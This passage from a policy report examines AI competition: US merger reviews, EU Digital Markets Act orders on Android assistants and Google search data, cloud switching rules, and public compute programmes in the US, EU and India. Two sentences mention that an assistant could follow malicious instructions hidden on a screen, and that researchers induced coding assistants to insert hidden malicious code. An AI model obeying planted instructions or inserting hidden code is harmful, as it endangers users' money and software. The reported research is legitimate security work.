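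Google's 2024 purchase of Cameyo is a less reassuring precedent. Cameyo's software let people run Windows applications on several kinds of device. According to Snyder, Google relaunched it only for its own ChromeOS. Earlier customers' contracts run for at most three years and do not renew automatically. Hugging Face is far more prominent, so users would notice a similar change sooner.

By 29 October the Justice Department had neither sued to stop the Hugging Face purchase nor announced a second request. It can still study the deal and negotiate conditions while the companies remain separate.

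### Forty-one deals and no lawsuit

A filing does not mean the government will object. Snyder listed 41 deals that Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta and Microsoft began between January 2024 and June 2026, and found that US agencies sued to block none of them. Nine were worth more than the filing threshold, including three licence-and-hire deals. The largest was Google's $32 billion purchase of Wiz, a security company whose products work across competing clouds. Google filed, and the Justice Department cleared the purchase after a review.

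The agencies did sue over two other large technology mergers, Hewlett Packard Enterprise's purchase of Juniper Networks and Synopsys's purchase of Ansys. In both cases the companies already competed directly, and they completed the deals after agreeing to sell overlapping businesses.

Snyder attributes the difference to evidence. An agency can measure the sales and prices of two established competitors that plan to merge, but when a giant buys a start-up, the agency has to show what the start-up would have become, and courts want more than a plausible account. In 2023 a judge let Meta buy Within, a maker of virtual-reality fitness software, because the FTC had not shown that Meta would otherwise have entered that market itself. Monopoly cases are easier to prove in this respect because the conduct has already happened. On this view, closing the filing loophole would give the agencies earlier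 notice and more documents, but they would still have to show what would have happened without the deal.

The count of 41 is weaker evidence than it may seem. It includes no deals by Nvidia, and Snyder's list of purchases above the threshold omits Meta's investment in Scale AI. The count also misses any deals that the threat of a lawsuit deterred. And China did block one of the 41, Meta's purchase of the AI agent company Manus.

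Snyder also examined ten of the deals closely and found that the 2023 guidelines offered grounds to challenge every one. But the sample was chosen partly to include deals that seemed to fit those guidelines, so it cannot show what proportion of the 41 were suspect. Neither the ten nor the 41 can show whether competition suffered, and Snyder draws no conclusion on that. Snyder also says it is unclear whether the absence of cases was good or bad.

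### Do these exits encourage new companies?

Many founders and investors expect to sell to a larger company, and that prospect helps justify the risk of a start-up. Snyder argues that fewer people would found start-ups if governments systematically stopped the big platforms from buying them. The same reasoning applies to licence-and-hire deals.

An invented example makes the argument more exact. A start-up needs $100 million. It has a 5 per cent chance of becoming an independent company worth $1 billion, and a 15 per cent chance of a sale to the market leader for $500 million. Otherwise it fails. Its expected value is

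0.05 × $1,000 million + 0.15 × $500 million = $125 million

so investors will fund it. If the law forbids every sale, the expected value falls to $50 million and they will not.

Merger control rarely forbids every sale, though. If it stops only the leader from buying, and the next-best bidder would pay $400 million, the expected value is $110 million and investors still fund the start-up. If that bidder would pay only $300 million, the expected value falls to $95 million and investors stay away. The harm from blocking a leader's purchase therefore depends on how much less others would pay, and a leader may bid more partly because it gains from removing a competitor.

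The argument is also about how many companies start, which matters less for concentration if the successful ones end up inside the same few firms. OpenAI also wanted to buy Windsurf, so blocking Google's deal would not necessarily have left Windsurf's investors with nothing. Inflection had little revenue, and it is much less clear that anyone but a very large company would have paid $650 million for its team.

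## The EU's Digital Markets Act: AI assistants, search data and cloud

The EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA) of 2022 puts ongoing duties on gatekeepers, large platform companies that many businesses depend on to reach their customers. Merger control, by contrast, applies only when companies make a deal. Google gave its assistant, Gemini, better access to Android phones than competing assistants have without needing to buy another company, so there was no merger to review. Under the DMA, the European Commission, which enforces EU competition law, can order Google to give competing assistants equal access.

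### How the Act works

A company becomes a gatekeeper for a particular service only when the Commission designates it as one. The Act lists the kinds of service that can qualify, including search engines, operating systems, virtual assistants and cloud computing. It presumes that a company is a gatekeeper if the company has annual EU turnover of at least €7.5 billion or a market value of at least €75 billion, and if the service has at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU. The company can contest this presumption, and the Commission can designate a service below the thresholds after an investigation. Companies can also appeal a designation. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, the EU's General Court upheld Meta's designation for Messenger but annulled its designation for Facebook Marketplace.

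Google has had to comply with the Digital Markets Act since March 2024 for eight services, including Search and Android. The duties are broad. For instance, a search engine must share data with competitors, and an operating system must work as well with other companies' software as with the gatekeeper's own. Google and the Commission can disagree for years about what these duties require. To settle a disagreement, the Commission can issue a specification decision, which sets out in detail what the company must do. The Commission has six months to finish one. The decision is binding but carries no fine, because the Commission does not rule on whether the company has broken the law.

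Fines follow a separate finding of non-compliance. They can reach 10 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover, or 20 per cent for repeated breaches. The European Commission's *Commission fines Google €890 million for breaches of the Digital Markets Act* (2026) describes two such findings from July 2026. Google had favoured its own services in search results and had restricted app developers who wanted to tell customers about offers outside its app store. The investigations began in March 2024 and took 28 months. Because an AI model stays among the best-value options for only a few months, such delays make specification the more useful tool for AI.

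The Act's list of services does not include generative AI, and the Commission's April 2026 review did not add it. The existing categories still cover much of the market, because they reach AI products that are part of a listed service or depend on one. A chatbot that searches the web can count as a search engine, and an assistant on a phone depends on the operating system, which is a listed service. The list fits less well where a developer only sells access to a model, so some analysts propose separate neutrality rules for model providers.

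### Opening Android to other assistants

About 60 per cent of mobile users in the EU have an Android device. They can install ChatGPT or Claude, but Google reserves many of the phone's functions for Gemini. On 16 July 2026 the European Commission ordered Google to open 11 features to competing assistants (*Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android*, 2026). Google must do this free of charge, on other manufacturers' phones as well as its own. The Commission's questions and answers, *Alphabet specification proceedings*, sort the features into four groups.

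| What an assistant needs | Features that Google must open |
|---|---|
| A way for the user to start it | Holding down the home button; wake words |
| Knowledge of what the user is doing | Data that apps store on the phone; suggestions based on context; live input from the microphone, camera and screen |
| The ability to act | Tasks inside other apps; screen automation; phone settings |
| Computing resources | Google's on-device models; the means to run other models on the phone; running in the background |

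A wake word is a phrase, such as "Hey Google", that starts an assistant by voice. The phone has to listen for it constantly, even with the screen off, so it uses a small sound model that starts the full assistant only when it detects the phrase. Google must let other companies install sound models for their own wake words, though this duty covers only phones that already have the necessary chip. Google has an extra year, until August 2028, to let several assistants listen at once, so that a user could ask one for directions and another to draft an email.

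An assistant can act inside an app in two ways. Some app developers publish a list of tasks, such as "send a message", that an assistant can request directly. Google must open this channel to competitors and make Gmail, Calendar, Maps and several of its other apps available through it. If an app lists no suitable task, the assistant can use screen automation, which means opening the app in a separate virtual window and working through the menus as a person would. For example, it could read a shopping list in one app and order the items in a supermarket's app. Screen automation is riskier because an assistant that misreads a page, or follows a malicious instruction hidden there, could spend the user's money.

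When Google adds a function to any of the 11 features, it must offer that function to competitors at the same time as to its own services. Without this rule, Google could comply by sharing today's functions and reserve each improvement for Gemini. The decision would not cover an entirely new feature, though the Act's general duty would still apply.

### Who decides which assistants are safe?

Google says that phone makers already help to vet the assistants that get deep access to Android, and argued in *The DMA should not undercut security & privacy for Europeans* that the order would give outside apps "sensitive and powerful device permissions" without that check. Apple (2026) raised similar concerns about the April draft, including the risk that a phone listening for more wake words would record people by accident. Apple has an interest, since the same article of the Act applies to its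 iPhone software. *The DMA Compliance Trap* (2026), from EPICENTER, a network of free-market think tanks, proposed a compromise that would let any assistant have basic access to the system but limit deep access to those certified under the EU's cybersecurity law.

The final decision moved some way towards that idea. Google may limit five of the features to assistants that meet conditions on privacy, security and device integrity: screen automation, tasks inside apps, phone settings, stored app data and context-based suggestions. Google must publish the final conditions by 1 May 2027, and each application must get an answer within four weeks.

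These are also some of the features a competitor most needs. Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the Gate* (2026), a legal commentary that compares the draft with the final text, objects that Google will run the certification or approve the bodies that do. Google can also suspend a certified assistant if Google has consistent evidence of severe and immediate harm to users. Some of the conditions are hard to verify, such as a requirement that the assistant have advanced reasoning capabilities. In a March 2025 decision about the iPhone, the Commission insisted that a gatekeeper could not choose who benefits from interoperability.

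According to the commentary, the Commission also retreated from the draft in other ways. It moved the main deadline from early 2027 to August 2027 and cut the number of progress reports that Google must publish. In some places, it replaced a duty to provide a documented programming interface with a duty to provide the same functionality by some means. An outside developer can test a documented interface and complain when it fails. Under the looser wording, the Commission may have to run its own experiments to find out whether a competitor's assistant works as well as Gemini.

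The security risk justifies some kind of certification, especially for software that can operate a banking app. But that does not mean Google should be in charge of it, because an independent certifier could apply the same conditions without having a competing product to protect.

### WhatsApp and ordinary competition law

AI assistants can also reach users through messaging apps. Meta shut competing general-purpose assistants out of the programming interface that businesses use to send and receive WhatsApp messages, while offering its own assistant in the app. In June 2026 the Commission ordered Meta to restore free access, PPC Land reported. Authorities in Italy, Brazil and Türkiye have also issued orders on Meta's terms for rival chatbots.

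The Commission used interim measures under ordinary competition law, which are temporary orders that prevent damage while an investigation continues. It can use them against conduct that the DMA's list of duties may not mention, and it does not have to wait for a final ruling. But it has to build a case about one company's behaviour each time. The word "free" in the order matters because a chatbot exchanges far more messages with each user than an airline sending boarding passes does, so even a small fee per message could keep a chatbot out.

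### Sharing Google's search data

Google has held more than 90 per cent of the European search market for many years. When its users click on a result or rephrase a question, they show Google whether its results were useful. Google uses this data to improve its rankings, which helps it keep its users. A small search engine lacks this data, especially for unusual searches that its own users rarely make.

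The DMA already obliged Google to share this data, and Google opened a licensing programme in March 2024. According to PPC Land, which read the Commission's explanation of its July decision, the programme attracted one licensee in more than two years, and that company took only a small sample. The data was on average four and a half months old when it arrived. A full quarterly set cost between €1.6 million and €9.9 million, depending on the buyer's revenue. Google also withheld any query unless at least 30 signed-in users worldwide had typed exactly the same words in the past 13 months. This removed at least 90 per cent of unique queries, including most of the unusual ones that competitors wanted.

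From January 2027, Google must share much more search data. This will include queries, the results shown and their positions, and what users did next, including how long they looked at a result. Google can no longer wait a quarter before releasing the data, but it must wait at least seven days after each search. It does not have to share its algorithms.

Chatbots that search the web also qualify for Google's search data. When asked about yesterday's news, a chatbot typically runs a search and gives the language model the pages it finds, a step developers call grounding. Google argued that chatbots were virtual assistants and therefore had no right to the data. The Commission answered that the search part of a chatbot finds, indexes and ranks pages much as any search engine does. It also thought that Google's search data gave Gemini an advantage in grounding, which could extend Google's dominance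 from search to chatbots. Recipients may use the data to improve their search technology, but not to train general-purpose AI models.

### Making the data anonymous

Search histories can identify people even without names. In 2006 the internet company AOL released supposedly anonymous search logs, and journalists identified some users by reading their searches in sequence. The second part of the European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings* covers search data, and its anonymisation method has to prevent such identification while keeping the rare queries that make the data valuable.

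Google's old method would probably drop an invented query such as "quiet vegan café near Ghent station", because few people have typed those exact words. The new method works as follows.

1. Google removes account names, internet addresses and the time of day from each record.
2. It splits the query into its parts and checks whether each is common enough to share. The café query survives, because many people use all of its words. A query with a private person's full name or a bank account number does not, and neither does an unusually long one.
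3. It makes details such as location less precise, or drops the query, until at least 1,000 users share the same location, device type and language. Computer scientists call this k-anonymity, here with k equal to 1,000.
4. It links no more than three consecutive searches by the same person.

This leaves a gap because a combination of common words can still be unique, as Wolters Kluwer's *The European Commission Hits the Nail on the Head* points out, and the minimum of 1,000 applies to the details around the query, not to its text. Someone who already knew a lot about a person might recognise one of that person's searches. The Commission therefore also relies on contracts, which require recipients to keep the data in a separate computing environment, not to combine it with other data or try to identify anyone, and to pass an independent audit before they get access and every year afterwards.

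Google's privacy objections had some force when it first made them. In April it told a newsletter that its security team had needed less than two hours to link some queries in the Commission's proposed dataset to named users. Google wanted to keep the data, but critics without that motive also objected to the draft. They included the independent security researcher Lukasz Olejnik and Brave, whose own search engine could benefit from the sharing, according to TechRadar.

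The Commission then raised the minimum group from 50 users to 1,000, removed exact times, limited linked searches to three and added the separate computing environment. Google still says the order exposes private searches to unfamiliar companies without adequate anonymisation. Teresa Ribera, the EU's competition commissioner, rejected this the day after the decision (Hirst, 2026, *Consumers need not fear Google’s DMA privacy claims, EU’s Ribera says*). The April test is not evidence against the final method, but the gap described above leaves some risk. The Commission can reopen the decision if new tests show that the protection is failing.

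The number of objections during the public consultation is a poor guide to their quality. According to PPC Land, the Commission found that Google had contacted more than 60 outside parties, and Google confirmed that it had paid several respondents for taking part. The Commission says it judged every submission on its merits.

Critics also object to the order on principle, comparing it to expropriation, and the Trump administration lobbied against it, according to *EU order for Google search data draws concerns technical and political* (Hirst, 2026). Google paid to build the search engine that produced the data, and competitors could use its rankings to imitate its results. The decision forbids systematic copying, but an auditor may find it hard to tell copying from learning. In the order's favour, the data comes from users' behaviour, and no competitor can collect it at that scale by working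 harder.

### What the data will cost

Google based its old price on what similar data sold for. The new price has to follow the extra cost of sharing, plus a reasonable return on the capital that Google uses for it. Leaving out that return, a recipient's bill in the first year is

price = (a + A/n) + (b + B/m)

Here a is the one-off cost of connecting the recipient, and A is the one-off cost of building the system for everyone, which is divided by n, the number of recipients when the scheme opens. b is the yearly cost of serving the recipient, and B is the yearly cost of running the system, which is divided by m, the number of recipients that year. In later years the recipient pays only the yearly costs in the second bracket.

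In an invented example, the system costs €12 million to build and €3 million a year to run, and each recipient adds €300,000 at the start and €200,000 a year. If six companies join at the start, each pays €3 million in the first year and €700,000 a year after that. If only two join, each pays €8 million in the first year. A small search engine's bill depends heavily on how many others apply early. Companies that join later pay the same share of the building cost as the first ones did, so, based on the Commission's description, Google could recover more than it spent if many joined late.

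Google may charge an extra margin in exceptional cases, for example when the recipient is itself large enough to be a gatekeeper, but never to small and medium-sized companies.

A low price for the data helps competitors but gives Google little reason to want customers. Wolters Kluwer's commentary contrasts this with patent licensing, where the owner earns money from each licence and the usual risk is an excessive fee. Google has more to gain from delaying access or supplying poor data. The decision sets deadlines, but it does not give competitors temporary access while Google and the Commission argue about the price.

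Applicants need at least 50,000 monthly users in the EU. They must also have offered search there for two years, or be less than two years old and have raised more than €50 million. These conditions keep out shell companies that only want the data, but also talented teams with little money, the entrants that most need help with fixed costs.

### The American search case

An American court has ordered some of the same measures through a slower process. In 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search, in a case the Justice Department brought in 2020. In September 2025 he ordered Google to share some search data with qualified competitors and barred it from making exclusive deals to distribute Search, the Chrome browser or the Gemini app. Google may still pay phone makers and browser companies to feature its products. The judge refused to make Google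 sell Chrome.

The ban on exclusive deals addresses rivals' difficulty in reaching users, which access to data alone cannot fix. Even a search engine with excellent results gains few users if every new phone opens with Google and the manufacturer has promised to install nothing else. But as long as Google can pay for placement, it can usually outbid smaller companies, because each extra search is worth more to the company that sells the most advertising. Selling Chrome would have taken away one of Google's own channels, but the new owner might have sold the default position back to Google.

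Google has appealed both the monopoly ruling and the order to share data (Feiner, 2026, *Google appeals search monopoly ruling, says it won business ‘fair and square’*). If it overturns the ruling, all the remedies lose their legal basis. The European order does not depend on proof that Google broke the law, so an appeal there would have to challenge Google's designation, its duty to share data or the details of the measures. Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Comments on the Proposed Measures for Google Search Data Sharing* (2026) called the European measures a useful model for other jurisdictions.

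### Changing cloud provider

Cloud customers face two kinds of vendor lock-in. Providers have charged fees, often called egress fees, when a customer moves data out. And software built around one provider's databases, security settings and AI tools may not run on another's.

For many customers, free data transfers would remove the smaller part of the cost of switching cloud providers. In an invented example, a company stores 500 terabytes and pays a transfer fee of €0.05 per gigabyte, so moving everything costs €25,000. If ten engineers then spend six months adapting its software, at €10,000 a month each, that costs another €600,000. Transfer fees would make up a larger share of the cost for a company with huge archives and simple software.

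The EU's Data Act deals with both parts and covers cloud providers of every size. Since September 2025, customers have been able to leave with at most two months' notice, and providers have had to help them move, normally within 30 days. Providers may charge for the switch, but no more than it costs them, until switching charges end on 12 January 2027. A provider of basic computing must also help the customer reach comparable performance on the new service, while providers of more complete software must offer open interfaces and let customers export their data in a usable format. Customers who use two clouds side by side, such as an AI developer that stores its data with one company and rents chips from another, can still face transfer fees, limited to the provider's cost.

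The Commission wants to extend DMA duties to the EU's two largest cloud providers, Amazon Web Services (AWS) and Microsoft Azure. In November 2025 it opened investigations into both and began examining whether the Act can deal with unfair practices in cloud computing, according to Bloomberg's *Amazon’s AWS and Microsoft Azure Face EU Probe Into Cloud Power* (2025). Neither service meets the Act's numerical thresholds, as The Next Web's *Brussels moves to put AWS and Azure under its toughest tech rules* (2026) explains. Those thresholds suit consumer platforms better, because a bank that rents servers counts as one customer even though millions of people may use its app.

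In June 2026 the Commission nevertheless took the preliminary view that both services were gatekeepers. According to Stan (2026), in *EU set to name AWS and Azure DMA gatekeepers in November*, its reasons were that both have large, long-standing customer bases that find switching costly, and that both keep much of the new demand for AI computing within their own products. The Commission made no decision in November. On 6 December Pritchard (2026), in *EU Set to Name AWS and Azure Gatekeepers Under the DMA*, wrote that two unnamed sources had told Reuters designation was coming, but the Commission had not confirmed it. The companies would have six months to comply after a decision, so no duty could begin before mid-2027.

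AWS argues that the Data Act already regulates cloud services and that a second set of rules could deter investment in Europe. The two laws do overlap on switching between cloud providers, but the DMA also limits how far a gatekeeper can favour its own products. That limit matters to AI developers that sell their models through the cloud of a company that also makes models.

Microsoft complained that the Commission had overlooked Google Cloud and Gemini, TechSpot reported. Microsoft would like its competitor to bear the same burden, but the complaint has some merit. Amazon, Microsoft and Google together hold most of the world cloud market. If it becomes easier to leave Amazon and Microsoft and many customers move to Google, Google will become a stronger competitor without any benefit to smaller providers. However, the third-largest company usually has more to gain from easy switching than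 from locking in its existing customers, and the Data Act will also stop Google from charging customers to switch.

### What anyone can measure so far

The available figures concern the Act's earlier remedies. A University of Antwerp analysis from July 2026, which PPC Land described, found that the DMA had moved about six million EU users to the Firefox browser, while Google kept about 90 per cent of the search market. It also found that the Act had so far helped Firefox and Microsoft's Bing more than European challengers. Its author thinks the same could happen with search data, because Bing and DuckDuckGo already have the systems to use it, while Ecosia and Qwant would have to build them first. In that case, search would still become more contestable, but the Act would do little to produce European competitors.

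Most of the duties that bear on AI have not begun.

| Duty | Start |
|---|---|
| Google shares search data on the new terms | January 2027 |
| Cloud providers stop charging customers to switch | 12 January 2027 |
| Google opens the Android features | By 1 August 2027 |
| Android phones listen for several assistants at once | By 1 August 2028 |
| AWS and Azure follow DMA rules | Six months after any designation |

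The search-data order has an unusually clear baseline because the old programme had only one licensee. If several companies sign up in 2027 and their results improve on rare queries, much of that change will be due to the order. The Android order applies only in Europe, so researchers could compare how many Android users choose an assistant other than Gemini there and elsewhere, before and after August 2027. That comparison would not work if Google opened the same features worldwide.

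## Public computing: the US research resource, EU AI factories and India's subsidised chips

Equal access to Android phones or search data helps only those who already have an AI product. Developing a model takes chips, and people who cannot afford a data centre usually rent from a hyperscaler, accept its free credits or work for a company that has one. Public compute is an alternative that lowers entrants' fixed costs and lets researchers study and check other people's models without asking a large company for money or permission.

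Training a frontier model takes many thousands of chips for months, while a university team can test a small trained model on a handful. Researchers with enough chips can examine how an open-weight model works inside, but even they can usually test a closed model only through its developer's interface and on the developer's terms.

### The American research resource

The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) gives American researchers one place to apply for time on other organisations' computers. The National Science Foundation (NSF), a federal agency that funds university research, started it as a pilot in January 2024 with 14 other agencies and 28 private partners, according to NSF's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource*. Nvidia, OpenAI and Microsoft were among the partners. The San Diego Supercomputer Center (2024) helped manage the pilot's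 credits for Amazon's and Microsoft's clouds.

The cloud company Voltage Park gave the NAIRR pilot a million hours on Nvidia's H100 chips, according to its *5 Ways the NAIRR Pilot is Expanding Access to AI Research Resources* (2025). That equals about 114 chips running for a year. Divided among 900 teams, it would give each team eight chips for about six days, enough for many experiments but far too little to train a large model.

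Of the pilot's first 35 projects, 27 ran on NSF-funded systems, according to the Department of Energy's *National AI Research Resource Pilot Awards First Round Access to 35 Projects*. Reviewers had approved 50 projects, but NSF's director said there were not enough resources for all of them, according to FedScoop's *NSF, Energy announce first 35 projects*.

Researchers, teachers and students based in the US can apply. Reviewers consider requests every month, and a three-page proposal is enough for a small starting allocation, according to Granted AI's *NSF Just Made the NAIRR Permanent*, a vendor's guide for applicants. Successful teams get computing, data and software but no money for their research, as NSF's *Broadening Access to AI Resources Through NAIRR Pilot* (2024) explains. A team without a grant for salaries may therefore struggle to use its allocation.

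By early 2026 the NAIRR pilot had supported more than 600 research teams and 6,000 students, according to NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years*. *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026) put its reach at about 900 research teams and educators by 1 September, when NSF awarded $35 million over five years for a permanent operations centre. The San Diego Supercomputer Center leads the new centre with the Texas Advanced Computing Center.

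The $35 million covers NAIRR's operations, not the computing it provides. It averages $7 million a year and pays for coordination, a single website, training and user support. It cannot pay for research or new machines, according to GrantExec's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource*. Other budgets pay for those. According to NSF (2026), its computing-infrastructure office alone awarded $249 million in fiscal 2025, and a large new facility in Texas that will serve NAIRR's users has separate funding. None of these sums includes the donated chip hours.

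Because the new centre is independent of companies, it relies on the government for money, through NSF's normal yearly appropriations. In 2025 NSF cancelled many existing grants, including some on detecting deepfakes, according to Government Executive's *The National Science Foundation is building out the government’s AI research infrastructure*.

### Europe's AI factories

The EU and participating countries buy supercomputers together through the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC JU). In January 2026 its machines had 30,324 GPUs from Nvidia and AMD, with another 27,104 from Nvidia on the way, according to EuroHPC JU's *AI Factories Update* (2026). Scientists in many fields share the machines.

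An AI factory combines one of these supercomputers with data, training and technical help. EuroHPC JU has chosen 19 sites, and the largest should have about 25,000 advanced chips each. Another 13 centres, called antennas, have no new machine of their own but give users remote access. In January, ten of the 19 factories were still waiting for new machines and six were offering older ones in the meantime.

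AI start-ups and other small AI companies pay nothing for innovation projects, while other industrial users can pay for what they use. LUMI, the supercomputer in Finland, offers beginners a small allocation within two working days. Companies that know how to use a supercomputer can get up to 50,000 GPU-hours, enough to run about 70 chips for a month, with approval in four working days. Larger requests wait for a cut-off date. EuroHPC JU has counted 2,334 projects across its systems since late 2021, but this figure includes ordinary science and does not show what share of the machines' capacity people used.

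### Seven gigafactories and a promise to buy

The gigafactories are a much larger step, and private consortia will own them. Each should cost €4 billion to €5 billion and draw 100 to 250 megawatts, according to EuroHPC JU's *AI Factories/AI Gigafactories* (2026). The call for bids opened on 30 July 2026, with these terms for each site:

| | Smaller sites (up to four) | Larger sites (up to three) |
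|---|---|---|
| Advanced chips when complete | At least 75,000 | At least 100,000 |
| EU money, first phase | Up to €100 million | Up to €200 million |
| EU money, second phase | Up to €400 million | Up to €800 million |

The funding terms come from the Digital Skills and Jobs Platform's *EU AI Gigafactories call open until 12 November* (2026), and the chip counts from Open Future's *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026). If all seven gigafactories go ahead, the EU would pay up to €1 billion in the first phase and €4 billion in the second. National governments would match this, bringing public money to €10 billion, and private investors would supply about €20 billion. Only the first €1 billion of EU money is firm, because the rest depends on a budget that member states have not yet agreed.

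The public money will pay for computing time, not construction. Governments promise to buy hours once a site is running, which helps its owners borrow. The EU can commit at most 17 per cent of the cost of the computing equipment, or €510 million if the equipment cost €3 billion. Taxpayers are protected if a site never opens, but only consortia that can finance billions up front can bid. This arrangement may therefore spread access among users while leaving ownership with a few large investors.

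The owners also need customers for the remaining capacity. The think tank Open Future points out in *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026) that the rules let hyperscalers be anchor customers, large early buyers whose contracts help finance a site. Hyperscalers may run services there that fall outside the project's sovereignty conditions. Open Future objects that the most likely large buyers are the companies the EU wants to depend on less.

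That objection is strong, though the bidding rules partly address it. A consortium that relies on a few large customers must present a plan, with deadlines, for finding more among European users. How much this helps depends on whether anyone enforces the deadlines, since an owner with a long-term contract from a hyperscaler has little commercial reason to seek many small customers instead.

Investors have been slower to commit than to express interest. An informal call drew 77 proposals for 60 sites, according to the European Commission's *AI gigafactories*. But Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026) reported that nobody had submitted a formal bid by 22 October. This is weak evidence of failure, because the deadline was still three weeks away and bidders often wait. The deadline for smaller sites later moved to 4 February 2027 so that governments could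 complete their budget procedures, according to EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026). On 30 November, El Derecho's *Bruselas amplía la convocatoria para las gigafactorías de IA de la UE* (2026) reported an extension to 30 December, presumably for the larger sites.

Nokia, Telia, Verda, Nscale and Skeleton are bidding together for an AI gigafactory site in the Nordic and Baltic region (Stan, 2026, *Five firms team up to bid for a Nordic-Baltic AI gigafactory*). Winning sites have up to 18 months to begin operating, so most of their capacity is unlikely to be available before the second half of 2028.

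### India pays for hours on private machines

India's government approved the IndiaAI Mission in March 2024 with a budget of about $1.2 billion over five years. The mission mostly leaves private cloud companies to buy the chips. These companies bid to supply computing at set prices, and the government pays part of each approved user's bill. The original target was 10,000 GPUs. By March 2026 the companies had offered 38,231, according to New Kerala's *IndiaAI Mission onboards 38,231 GPUs, 190 projects approved* (2026).

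Start-ups, small businesses, researchers, students and public bodies can apply. Of the first 190 approved projects, 78 came from government entities and 46 from start-ups and small businesses.

The government advertises an average price of about ₹65, or roughly 75 US cents, per GPU-hour. Lokmat Times' *IndiaAI Mission* (2025) reported that an H100, which is better suited to training large models, costs users ₹92 an hour. The lowest bid for an H100 was ₹153, according to veda.ng, a personal website that compiles official records and press reports. A 40 per cent subsidy would account for the difference. Singh (2026), in *India's AI compute race*, quotes a consultant who puts the usual subsidy at 40 to 60 per cent.

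Even at India's subsidised rate of ₹92 per GPU-hour, a start-up that runs 64 H100s day and night for 30 days would pay about $49,000 for 46,080 GPU-hours. In Europe, a small AI company could get the same number of hours free, though perhaps on different chips.

Most of India's chips have been idle. An official letter to the cloud companies, which the *Economic Times* reported and veda.ng cites, gave these figures:

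| Stage | GPUs | Share of those committed |
|---|---|---|
| Committed by cloud companies | 33,099 | 100% |
| Assigned to users | 12,638 | 38% |
| In use | 7,418 | 22% |

More than 20,000 chips never reached a user, and another 5,220 were assigned but unused. telecomlive's *Underused GPUs raise questions about IndiaAI capacity build-out* (2026) attributes this to slow deployment, slow allocation and users' lack of money. Adding chips would not solve the allocation or money problems.

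Chips suited to frontier training can be scarce while others sit idle. Omprakash Subbarao, who runs a research and development organisation at the Indian Institute of Science, told Singh that much of the stock is better suited to inference. Users also complained that leases are limited to seven days. A team that needs ten days to adjust a model has to hope it can renew its lease partway through.

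Experts in India disagree about whether to spread the chips widely. Hari Balaji of the consultancy EY wants the government to concentrate them on a few capable developers, because scale matters so much for frontier models. Subbarao would guarantee researchers in Indian languages and AI safety a basic allocation with little paperwork, and give start-ups more as they showed results. India has partly followed Balaji's approach, reportedly granting the developer Sarvam the use of 4,096 H100s for six months. That may give the country a stronger competitor to foreign developers, but it does little to increase the number of independent teams there.

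### Too small for the frontier?

The gigafactories are the largest of these programmes, so they offer the most favourable comparison with private spending. The $660 billion that the OECD expects the five largest American technology firms to invest in 2026 comes to about $1.8 billion a day. At an assumed exchange rate of $1.15 to the euro:

| Gigafactory money | In dollars | Equivalent spending by the five firms in 2026 |
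|---|---|---|
| €2 billion: first-phase EU money, matched by states | $2.3 billion | About 30 hours |
| €10 billion: all planned public money | $11.5 billion | About 6 days |
| €30 billion: public and private money | $34.5 billion | About 19 days |

The gap may be even wider. Kuehn and Chawla's *Behind the Billions* lists 2026 spending plans for Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta that add up to at least $720 billion. But these worldwide budgets also cover things like warehouses and offices, and much of the computing serves customers, so the total is more than a developer needs to train one model.

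Existing public programmes cannot match the leading developers, as critics say. A completed gigafactory might let a European developer train a very large model, but only if that developer had a large share of the site for months. Every other user would then have to wait or go elsewhere, so the same chips could not support hundreds of small projects at the same time.

Frontier training is a poor test of NAIRR, however, because most of its users have other goals. Researchers at the University of Louisiana at Lafayette used its computers to attack AI coding assistants, and found that they could make them insert hidden malicious code into output that looked normal. Doctoral students at the University of Utah have been testing the reliability of compressed language models, which are cheaper to run, according to NSF's *U.S. NAIRR pilot brings cutting-edge AI resources to researchers and educators*.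 A team at Northeastern University is building a system that lets other researchers examine the internal calculations of large models. AI developers might have little reason to pay outsiders for such work, especially if the results could embarrass them.

### Who gets the money

All three programmes depend heavily on American chip designers. The European Commission has signed letters of intent with Nvidia, AMD and Qualcomm to secure hardware for the gigafactories. India's cloud companies have offered several kinds of Nvidia chip and Google's AI chips, according to ICAI's *IndiaAI Mission Accelerates AI Infrastructure with 3,850 GPU and TPU Boost*. Public compute can therefore help model developers compete while increasing sales for chip designers, the most concentrated part of their supply chain.

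The extra sales do not matter much to Nvidia. If India spent the mission's entire five-year budget on Nvidia chips, it would equal about 1.2 per cent of the company's revenue in a recent quarter. For the same reason, a boycott would barely weaken the company. Public buyers can do more for competition by choosing other suppliers' chips and paying for the software work that makes them usable. EuroHPC JU's AMD machines give researchers a reason to do that work.

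The programmes differ more at the cloud layer. *Govt Spending on AI Makes India a Draw for Cloud Firms* (Das, 2025) reported that Indian companies such as Reliance Jio, Tata Communications and Yotta supply most of the subsidised GPUs. India's subsidy therefore supports competitors to the hyperscalers, although low use leaves those companies with expensive idle machines. In the US, cloud credits may instead help the hyperscalers. Researchers pay nothing at first, but vendor lock-in may turn a team into a paying customer when the credits run out.

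### Did it create anything new?

The evidence on start-ups is thin. NSF includes small companies among the users it wants to help, but the five projects it highlighted after two years were all academic research. India chose 12 model developers from more than 500 proposals. The government's Press Information Bureau calls all 12 start-ups, but one is a laboratory of the large technology company Tech Mahindra and another is a group led by the Indian Institute of Technology Bombay. A company's selection also does not show that it exists because of the programme.

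The research results are more concrete, but it is hard to know which would have been possible without public help. The University of Washington's David Baker, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, received 5,000 hours on a Texas supercomputer through NAIRR. A scientist that prominent could probably have found computing time elsewhere, but a team at a small university might be unable to do a project without those hours.

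Researchers could estimate the effect of public computing time by comparing the 35 projects that NAIRR supported in its first round with the roughly 15 others that reviewers approved but it could not initially support. They could track how many teams in each group finished their work, published their models or founded companies. The comparison would be rough, because the groups are small and reviewers may have put the best projects first. It would still be more informative than counting users, because it would show what happened to similar teams that had to look elsewhere for computing time.

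## China: competing developers, open models and state direction

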